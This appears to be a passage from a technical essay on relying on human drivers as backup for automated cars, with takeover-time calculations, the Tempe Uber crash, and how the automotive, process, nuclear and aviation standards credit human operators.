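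Laboratory tasks are also easier than driving in that their signals come much more often. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour. McWilliams and Ward list 15 critical events in 40 minutes for the 2018 experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, or one every 2 minutes 40 seconds. They also cite an analysis of a partly automated car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, that is once every two and a half to four hours. People miss more signals when signals are rare, so a driver on the road could do worse than the participants in a simulator.

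The objection weakens the case that detection declines steadily over half an hour, but it gives little reason to think drivers miss few failures. People still missed many signals in the complex tasks where the decline disappeared, and a safety proof depends on the number of misses, whether or not it grows during the drive.

Recordings of ordinary driving do not supply that number either. Wang and Zhou compared approaches to a slower car that ended in a takeover with others in which the automation stayed on. A takeover was more likely if the automated car was closing in faster than their model of human braking predicted. Drivers apparently noticed that the car was waiting longer to brake than they would. But the collection consists of takeovers, so it omits drivers who failed to notice a fault and came to no harm.

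### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and to intervene when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

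| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 s | The classification changed several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 s | The software determined that a collision was imminent, and a built-in delay held back its response for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looked back at the road |
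| 0.2 s | A warning sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 s | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

For more than four seconds, Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and gave the operator no sign of this. It never recognised her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving and left emergency stops to the operator, who braked only after the impact.

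The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, and was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected Herzberg. At that speed it could stop in about 24 metres with braking of 8 metres per second squared. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers who were steering by hand took 1.23 seconds to react, and in that time this car would travel another 24 metres. A driver who reacted that quickly and braked that hard could therefore have stopped in time if they had noticed Herzberg about 2.5 seconds before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

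The operator had been glancing down throughout the trip, and phone records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. Because the operator had stopped watching the road, the case is weak evidence about whether a person who is trying to watch will miss things. It does show that a backup whose only instruction is to pay attention can be unavailable when the system needs it.

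The investigators gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera inside the car recorded the operator's face, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

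## How long must the automation stay safe by itself if a person is the backup?

A car that hands over to its driver must stay safe by itself from the takeover request until the driver has steady control. With a human backup, the proof horizon therefore has two parts:

horizon = takeover time + time to regain stable control.

Both parts vary between drivers, so the engineer first has to choose what percentage of takeovers the horizon should cover. If it covers 99%, one takeover in a hundred will last longer than the period for which the automation is proven safe.

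### From seconds to metres

The calculation requires the average, spread and shape of the distribution of takeover times. The example below uses an average of 2.72 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues found across their 129 studies.

The spread is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues print a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds next to their average, but it describes how much the averages of 520 groups differed from each other. An engineer needs to know how much drivers in the same situation differ. Liang and colleagues list this for 28 groups from three experiments, with standard deviations from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. The example assumes 1.5 seconds. It also assumes that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. That distribution has the parameters

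σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 2.72)²) = 0.2655, so σ = 0.515,

μ = ln(2.72) − σ²/2 = 0.868.

A given share of drivers respond within exp(μ + zσ) seconds, where z comes from a table of the normal distribution. For 99% of drivers, z is 2.326, which gives 7.9 seconds.

The driver then needs time to brake or change lanes. Liang and colleagues call this the takeover buffer, and propose that a car set its time budget by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. To estimate the buffer, they subtracted observed takeover times from the time budgets that various experimenters had recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. In one experiment with buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit the researchers had set. The last two columns of the table use four seconds.

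| Share of drivers covered | Takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h | Horizon with a 4 s buffer | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s | 86 m | 6.4 s | 230 m |
| 99% | 7.9 s | 285 m | 11.9 s | 430 m |
| 99.9% | 11.7 s | 420 m | 15.7 s | 570 m |
| 99.999% | 21.4 s | 770 m | 25.4 s | 920 m |
| 99.9999% | 27.6 s | 1,000 m | 31.6 s | 1,140 m |

Under these assumptions, about 0.27% of drivers, or one in 370, have not touched the controls ten seconds after the request. If the last four seconds are needed as the buffer, drivers must respond within six seconds, and 3.7% of them fail to do so.

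A fixed buffer is probably too short for the slowest drivers. Liang and colleagues expect people who take longer to respond to need a longer buffer, because whatever slowed them down, such as dense traffic or a demanding task, also makes the manoeuvre harder. The automation cannot guarantee safety during the buffer if the driver is already steering, so it has to hand over the car with enough clear road left, and the proof has to show that it does.

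### How far to trust the tail

Nobody has data for the lower rows of the table. To observe the slowest takeover in a million, researchers would need something like a million takeovers, and the 129 studies had 4,556 participants in total. The horizons in those rows therefore depend heavily on the assumed spread of takeover times. With the same average, the one-in-a-million takeover time is about 10 seconds if the standard deviation is 0.80 seconds and about 42 seconds if it is 1.84 seconds.

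The shape of the curve matters as much. A gamma distribution, which is also right-skewed, can have the same average as the log-normal and the same standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Its 99% value is 7.4 seconds, close to the log-normal's 7.9, and an experiment with 30 drivers could not distinguish the two. But its one-in-a-million value is 16 seconds instead of 28. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 400 metres in those 12 extra seconds.

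Zhang and colleagues recommend that experimenters publish every takeover time, so that later reviews can study the whole distribution. That would improve the estimate for the slowest driver in a hundred, and perhaps in a thousand, but not in a million.

The table also leaves out the tendency of drivers to take longer, up to a point, when they have more time. Wang and Zhou cite evidence that people begin to brake when looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, has built up far enough, rather than after a fixed reaction time. For a car doing 130 km/h, a stationary vehicle has a looming value of 0.36 per second at 100 metres but only 0.036 at one kilometre, where the view ahead gives the driver almost no reason to hurry. According to an experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers may even mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they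 then decide not to respond.

### Drivers who never take over

Some drivers do not respond at all, and the log-normal curve leaves them out. If q is the share of takeovers in which the driver never responds, then

chance of failure = q + (1 − q) × chance that a responding driver is too late.

Suppose q, the chance that a driver never responds, is one in 1,000. If the driver has ten seconds to respond, the chance of failure is about 0.1% + 0.27% = 0.37%. It falls to 0.102% with 20 seconds and to 0.1% with a minute, and more time doesn't lower it further. If the safety target is one failure in 10,000 takeovers, no horizon is long enough to meet it, because extra time only helps drivers who are going to respond.

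Experiments provide little evidence about the size of q. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) put 118 people in a simulated car at 110 km/h and gave them eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle. They excluded five from the analysis because of technical problems or takeovers they considered improper, such as "no response to take-over request", but do not report how many failed to respond. If just one of the 118 did not respond, the rate would be 0.8%, thousands of times more than a one-in-a-million target allows.

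Drivers can also respond in time and crash anyway, as the same experiment illustrates. Schnebelen and colleagues took their scenario from an earlier study. The car ahead moves over to reveal the obstacle, while two faster cars approach in the lane the driver wants to enter. After three seconds, the first of them is in the blind spot. The driver can move between the two, slow down and wait for both to pass, or brake to a stop. In the earlier study, 59% of participants hit another vehicle. The scenario was unusually hard, so this figure doesn't estimate the crash rate on ordinary roads, but a complete calculation still needs a third term for drivers who take over in time and do the wrong thing.

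Sleep affects both parts of the horizon. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before the test, then let them sleep in a reclined seat while a simulator drove. The car later raised the backrest and gave them 30 seconds to take over, with a warning tone every five seconds. If they did not, it stopped by itself. Thirty seconds is longer than the one-in-a-million value in the table, which is for people who are awake.

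Drivers who have been asleep need time to recover after waking. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues now report that sleepers woken from those stages had a faster heartbeat while their brain activity still resembled sleep. They recommend giving such people enough time to recover before they take over, but don't say how much. They cite aviation guidelines that advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On a 2011 Air Canada flight, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. If a driver needed as long as the guidelines advise, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to drive itself safely for another 32 to 43 kilometres. It can plan a handover that far ahead of a motorway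 exit, but not ahead of an unexpected obstacle such as a broken-down lorry.

### Stopping without the driver

For comparison, suppose the car stops itself by braking at a steady 4 m/s², half the hard braking assumed in earlier examples. From 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, it needs

36.1 / 4 = 9.0 seconds and 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres.

The machine's nine-second stop takes about as long as the 99% takeover time, but the car covers much less ground because it is slowing down. A driver who responds after 7.9 seconds has travelled 285 metres before doing anything. The machine's stopping time also has no long tail of slow cases, apart from those caused by brake faults and changes in road grip, which engineers can measure and allow for.

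A car can combine the two by calling the driver first and stopping if nobody responds. With a ten-second budget, it calls the driver 361 metres before its limit and must start braking when 163 metres remain. That is 5.5 seconds after the call, when about 5% of drivers in the example have not yet responded. To give 99.9% of them time to respond before it brakes, the car would have to call about 590 metres before its limit.

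Stopping in a live motorway lane carries its own risk, because the drivers behind could be killed if they don't notice the stationary car in time, and they get no request to alert them. The 163 metres are therefore only the length of road ahead that the proof has to cover, and covering it does not establish that the car is safe once it has stopped.

### Failures per hour

Engineers usually state safety targets per hour of operation. For a car that calls its driver, the rate is

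dangerous failures per hour = requests per hour × chance that a takeover fails.

Suppose the car makes one request per 100 hours and the target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in ten million hours. Both numbers are assumptions. The chance of failure may then be at most

10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵,

which is one takeover in 100,000.

A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow failed takeovers alone to cause critical crashes about as often as New York taxis had them from all causes. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, calculate that the city's 13,437 medallion taxis drive about 941 million miles a year. The taxis had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. If we also assume they averaged 13 mph, that is about one per ten million hours.

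A ten-second limit misses the target by a wide margin. If 0.27% of drivers respond too late, one request per 100 hours leads to a failed takeover about every 37,000 hours, roughly 270 times too often. The designer has several ways to close the gap:

- Lengthen the time for the driver's response to 21.4 seconds, or 25.4 seconds with the buffer. This relies on the tail of the curve, and works only if fewer than one driver in 100,000 never responds.
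- Make requests rarer. With 0.27% of takeovers failing, the car could make only one request in about 27,000 hours. Someone who drives for an hour a day would receive one in more than 70 years.
- Make a failed takeover less dangerous, for example by stopping the car. The formula treats every failed takeover as a dangerous failure. If only one in ten led to a crash, the permitted chance of failure would rise to one in 10,000.

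Making takeover requests rarer would also remove the practice that helps drivers take over faster, since a driver who gets one request in a lifetime will have no earlier takeovers to learn from.

### How many takeovers would be enough?

Testing avoids the question of what the tail looks like, because it is possible to count failures without assuming a curve. Suppose the true chance of failure is p and n takeovers all succeed. If the takeovers are independent, the probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it is below 5%, an engineer can rule out p, or anything larger, with 95% confidence. The boundary is

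(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so

n ≈ 3 / p.

By the rule of three, a manufacturer needs 300,000 takeovers without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they fail no more than once in 100,000 times. The exact formula gives 299,572. The rule is less accurate for small samples. For 28 takeovers without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 10.7% on the failure rate, and the exact limit is 10.1%.

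If failures occur, the test has to be longer. The exact binomial bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer in n takeovers is 5%:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i takeovers out of n.

| Failures observed | Takeovers needed to show at most 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
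| 2 | 630,000 |
| 4 | 915,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to testing self-driving cars by the mile, so Koopman and Wagner call for tests at least about three times as long as the average interval between crashes. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, gives a range of three to ten times. For a car with one critical mishap per 100 million miles, that means up to a billion miles, in which he asks for fewer than ten mishaps. Nine would put the measured rate just below the target, but establishing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below it would require no more than four in a billion miles.

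Three hundred thousand takeovers is about 66 times the number of people in all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected. At one request per 100 hours, customers would have to drive 30 million hours to produce them. A simulator can make requests more often, but the takeovers must resemble those on the road, and because people speed up with practice, each participant provides only one unpractised takeover. Repeated takeovers by the same people also violate the assumption of independence. The 16,446 recordings collected by Wang and Zhou come from 364 drivers, who could easily include no one with a problem that affects one person in 1,000, such as sleeping through alarms.

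### When the car does not ask

In the cases so far, the automation detected that it was reaching its limit. Level 2 automation often does not, and the driver's time to respond starts running out when the failure happens, whether or not anyone has noticed. A controller that has not detected its own failure cannot respond by keeping the car safe for another ten seconds, so the time available depends on how far the car is from the barrier or the next lane and how fast it is drifting toward it.

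Late warnings leave drivers in almost the same position. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. One car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before crossing the line on average, when it was 0.2 metres away. The other asked 0.47 seconds before, at 0.36 metres. In the log-normal example, only about one driver in 400 responds within 0.56 seconds. A driver who was already watching the road might have acted before the request, but one who relied on it would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

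For a watcher who gets no signal, Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a simple model. They developed it for safety drivers, the people who supervise self-driving cars during tests on public roads. The car and its supervisor form one system, and the failures that reach the road include

failures of the automation per hour × chance that the supervisor fails to deal with them.

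The formula resembles the one for requests, except that the two factors depend on each other. Koopman and Osyk argue that a person's ability to supervise changes nonlinearly with the failure rate, so the job becomes harder as the automation improves. A developer who wants to argue that road testing is safe should therefore show that the supervisor is alert, responds in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise.

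The invented numbers below show how an improvement in the automation could make the whole system worse.

| Automation fails once every | Share of failures the watcher misses | A missed failure once every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 100 hours |
| 20 hours | 30% | 67 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 60% | 1,700 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 111,000 hours |

Between the first row and the second, the automation becomes 20 times more reliable, but the driver misses 30 times as large a share of its failures, so more failures go uncaught. The combined system becomes less safe whenever the share of failures missed grows by a larger factor than the number of failures falls. This has a limit because nobody can miss more than 100% of failures, and automation that hardly ever fails is safe even with an inattentive driver. The danger is at intermediate reliability, where failures are too rare to keep the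 driver alert but still common enough that missing them is unsafe.

Whether real drivers pass through such a region depends on a curve that nobody has measured. In the signal detection example from the previous section, the watcher missed 22% of failures when one judged moment in ten was a failure, and 79% when one in 1,000 was. The automation failed 100 times less often, but failures that the watcher also missed became only 28 times rarer, so overall safety still improved. Better automation is more likely to reduce overall safety if the watcher starts out very reliable, as a trained test driver might, because the share of misses then has much further to rise.

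A driver who catches most failures reduces the risk, but only by a small factor compared with what a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires. In the experiment reported by Rice University, drivers missed about one hazard in eight even in the first ten minutes. If a Level 2 driver missed the same share of dangerous failures and handled all the others, the automation could have one such failure every 1.25 million hours and still meet the target, compared with one every ten million hours without the driver. With the driver, the automation could fail eight times as often, but the developer would still have to show that it runs for more than a million hours between dangerous failures.

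## How much risk reduction do safety standards credit to a person?

For decades, engineers have accepted less reliable equipment where a person can step in when it fails. Chemical companies count on operators to respond to alarms, nuclear regulators decide how soon an operator's action may count in a safety analysis, and aircraft makers assume that pilots will correct certain malfunctions within seconds. Car makers use their own scale, from the standard ISO 26262.

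### Cars: the controllability classes

ISO 26262 is a functional safety standard that covers failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, traces functional safety to decades of practical experience in aerospace, process plants and other industries. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to kill). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means the car spends more than a tenth of its driving time in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability estimates how many drivers, or other people involved, could still avoid the harm.

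| Class | Meaning | Share of people who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Adding the three numbers gives the same level as the standard's table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with a lower sum, or a zero in any rating, need only ordinary quality management.

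*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) discusses a fault that produces an unwanted yaw moment, a force turning the car to one side. Drivers mostly steer against it, as they would in a gust of wind, and their success depends partly on how strong it is. Suppose this happens at motorway speed, where a crash could kill (S3), in a car that spends much of its time on motorways (E4). The controllability ratings below are illustrative. The last column gives the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures.

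| Strength of the pull | Controllability | Sum | Level | Hardware failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | C3 | 10 | D | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| Moderate | C2 | 9 | C | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| Weak | C1 | 8 | B | Below 10⁻⁷ |

If the engineers can show that nine drivers in ten would cope with a fault, the standard allows the hardware to fail ten times as often. This is consistent with one driver in ten failing to correct the fault. Moving from C2 to C1 does not change the hardware target, but the standard recommends less strict methods for design and testing.

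To support a C2 rating, ISO 26262 refers to a test from an earlier European code of practice, in which 20 drivers experience the fault and all 20 have to cope. By the binomial bound used earlier for takeovers, 20 successes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate below

0.05^(1/20) = 0.861,

or about 86%. This is less than the 90% that defines C2. Proving 90% would take 29 drivers without a failure, and proving the 99% needed for C1 would take 299, which the standard recognises may not be feasible. The test is also quite easy to pass with a system that does not deserve it. If only 90% of drivers could really cope, a group of 20 would still pass about one time in eight.

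Engineers therefore often rely on expert judgement. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa, 2015), expert riders rated faults on real motorcycles, and their ratings were similar. They rated unintended acceleration from C0 to C3, depending on its strength, and unintended deceleration in a turn as C0. Their agreement is reassuring, but an expert who expects a fault may find it much easier to control than a commuter who doesn't. The code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European car makers' research association, covers controllability, driver monitoring and misuse.

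ISO 26262 also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, holds a licence and takes due care. Someone who steers by hand usually meets these conditions, but automation tends to make drivers tired or inattentive, and the conditions exclude such drivers. In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 28% of drivers crashed into an object they were looking at. If the same share crashed in real traffic, the hazard would be rated C3, and the standard would credit the driver with no risk reduction. A Level 3 driver who is reading has even less chance of correcting a sudden steering fault.

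### Process plants: a factor of ten

Chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, to check whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. They estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed.

Suppose a faulty valve would overfill a tank once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a spill only once in 10,000 years. The safeguards together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. If an operator who responds to a high-level alarm fails one time in ten, the automatic shutdown may fail one time in 100, since

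0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.

Without credit for the operator, the shutdown could fail only one time in 1,000, which makes it considerably more expensive to build and test.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allow a factor of up to 100. The usual single credit assumes a failure chance of 0.1, which is a tenfold risk reduction. In Britain, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of no more than ten as a low-integrity function. Above ten, the company has to treat the alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems, which requires much stricter design, testing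 and documentation. HSE does not specify how reliable an operator is, and it warns that methods for estimating human reliability require expert use.

The 0.1 covers more than the person. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, points out that the instrument must work, the alarm must sound, nobody may have disabled or suppressed it, and the operator must know what to do. Sometimes two operators both have to act. If the sensor and alarm fail 2% of the time, the valve 3% and the operator 5%, the chance that something fails is

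1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.097,

so an operator who is right 19 times out of 20 barely earns the credit.

According to Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, a valid layer of protection must be independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers, able to stop the accident in time, kept in practice, and validated, with records that the company audits periodically. For an operator, keeping in practice means regular drills. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a guide from the American Center for Chemical Process Safety, uses a failure probability of 0.1 for a simple, well-documented response to a clear signal when the operator has at least ten minutes. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* also covers nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which so many alarms sound at once that the operator may miss the important one.

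Many companies are reluctant to count on people at all. Process Improvement Institute (2026) replies that automatic systems also fail, and that an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. This ability is useful, but it also lets an operator dismiss a real alarm as false.

A Level 3 car would have trouble meeting the independence condition. The same automation drives the car and requests the takeover, so a perception error that sends the car towards a barrier can also prevent the request. For nuclear plants, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2024) allows operators to be the backup for a failure of digital protection software only if the displays and controls they use are unlikely to fail from the same cause.

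### Nuclear plants: half an hour without help

Nuclear regulators give no credit for operator action during an initial period. In its guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to keep a reactor safe for about 30 minutes before any operator has to act, counted from when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the event itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives example minimums of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site.

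The designer has to prove that the pumps, valves and water supply suffice for at least half an hour without operator action. A car at 130 km/h covers 65 kilometres in half an hour.

ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule assumes that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms before they understand what has happened. It also gives designers a strong reason to install automatic systems with enough capacity. After 30 minutes, operators' actions are still not credited automatically. The plant's owner must estimate how long the crew needs to detect and diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out, and show that they would finish in time.

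The exception closest to driving is a crane driver, who may receive credit for reacting in less than 30 minutes. The crane driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and obvious, and stopping is always the right response. A motorist who is steering by hand is just as engaged, but stopping on a motorway is not always right. A Level 3 driver who is reading a book is not already in control, and stopping is not always right for them either.

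The American counterpart is ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (American Nuclear Society, 1994). That edition set minimum times that a plant's design had to provide before it could rely on an operator. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, had tested an early draft with 24 crews from three utilities in a control-room simulator. The draft required 5 minutes before the first manual action for fairly common events, 10 minutes for infrequent ones and 20 for the most severe.

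The crews' response times did not follow that pattern. In the one event from the 20-minute class, damage to a fuel element, an expected 95% of crews would respond within 22 seconds. For a leaking condenser tube, in the five-minute class, the corresponding time was 322 seconds, because operators had to check several instruments to find which of four condensers was leaking. Beare and colleagues concluded that the clarity of the alarm and the amount of diagnosis required explained the differences better than the severity of the event. They called the draft's time margins arbitrary.

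In their results, half the crews responded to a stopped feedwater pump within about 10 seconds, but it took 54 seconds for 95% to respond, over five times as long. In the earlier calculation for drivers, the 95% value was only 2.3 times the median. Each crew had three or four people, so the recorded time is that of whoever worked out the answer first, an advantage a lone driver does not have. In limited data, crews also left out required steps more than 5% of the time.

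In 1995, an advisory committee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended against using the standard to decide when operators' actions should be automated, because nobody had made its technical basis available for review. The committee repeated its concern in the NRC's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The standard's current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time that manual actions need.

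The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes plants that relied on operators without adequate justification. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, a revised procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a small pipe break. The plant had not tested the hardest case, in which a valve fails to close automatically, and its simulator could not reproduce that failure. The notice also cites ANSI/ANS-58.8, which lets a plant depend on an operator only where one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. Motorway driving often fails this condition because a single swerve into an occupied lane can kill someone.

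A time-reliability curve gives the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed an event after a given time. The best-known curve comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, in Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC. The table lists the curve's median estimates for a single abnormal event.

| Time since the alarm | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
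| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

At ten minutes the curve gives the same 0.1 that chemical companies commonly use. At one minute it gives no credit, although several of the alarms in Beare and colleagues' simulator got a response from nearly every crew within that time. The curve estimates errors in diagnosis, and those alarms required hardly any. Jung, Kim and Park (2024), in *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability*, note that the curve came from expert judgement more than four decades ago and that analysts still use it widely. The agreement at ten minutes therefore only weakly supports either number.

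The NRC's *Item B-17*, a 1982 assessment of whether to automate more operator actions, assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands during the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. By these figures, automating an early action would make failure 100 times less likely. The NRC acknowledged that its analysis was very uncertain and eventually closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training, improved emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies.

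### Aircraft: four seconds

Aircraft certification can credit pilots with much more risk reduction, although they have much less time to respond. Authorities classify each failure by its consequences and limit how often it may occur, usually to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a "major" failure, 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one. A failure that would destroy the aircraft unless promptly corrected can count as major if the analysis assumes that the pilots will correct it. The equipment may then fail 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic classification would allow.

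Boeing made this kind of assumption for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS function pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used one sensor at a time. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would promptly recognise and correct it. According to the 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

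In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had tested pilots by moving the stabilizer in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the test pilots faced one symptom, while the airline crews faced several alarms at once. Beare and colleagues found the same difference in the control room, where diagnosis determined how long people took. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions were consistent with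 industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, so the fault lay in the guidelines as well as in Boeing's use of them.

A correct response wasn't always enough. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but at the speed they had reached they could not turn the trim wheel by hand to move the stabilizer back. By then, the aircraft was probably in a state from which that response could not save it. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. These changes make safety depend far less on the pilots reacting quickly.

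Air France flight 447 shows that a quick reaction can itself be the problem. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of the Airbus A330 as it cruised over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected, and about a second later a co-pilot said he had the controls. By the measures used in driving research, this was an excellent takeover time, but he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

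France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that startle, the brief disruption of thought and movement after a surprise, played a major part in the loss of control. The crew never identified the stall, although the stall warning once sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

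This does not prove the skill loss that Bainbridge predicted for people who mostly watch automation. Casner and colleagues tested that prediction in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and abnormal scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots could use, and asked them what they were thinking about.

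The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. The sample of 16 pilots is too small to show how common the problem is, and the pilots knew they were being assessed. But the pattern suggests that practising steering alone would not restore the ability to understand what has failed, which a backup most needs in a case like Air France 447.

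### Comparing the four

| | Time before the person's action counts | Typical credit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (ISO 26262) | No minimum; the driver is assumed to be fit and attentive | Ten times as many hardware failures for C2 instead of C3 | Expert judgement, or a test with about 20 drivers |
| Process plants | Commonly at least 10 minutes | A factor of 10 for the alarm, operator and valve together | Convention, with validation at each site |
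| Nuclear plants | About 30 minutes | None before that; afterwards, whatever the analysis supports | Convention, expert judgement and simulator studies |
| Aircraft | About 4 seconds in the MCAS case | Up to a factor of 10,000 | Guidelines and pilots' responses in simulators |

The industry that allows people the least time to respond can also credit them with the most risk reduction, but the tasks differ between industries. A pilot or driver who corrects a sudden pull is already at the controls and mostly has to counter a movement, while a plant operator first has to find out what is wrong. This explains much of why some standards allow seconds and others minutes. Unlike most motorists, pilots are also selected, trained and tested regularly. In the 737 MAX accidents, pilots had to diagnose a problem that Boeing had treated as needing only a quick correction.

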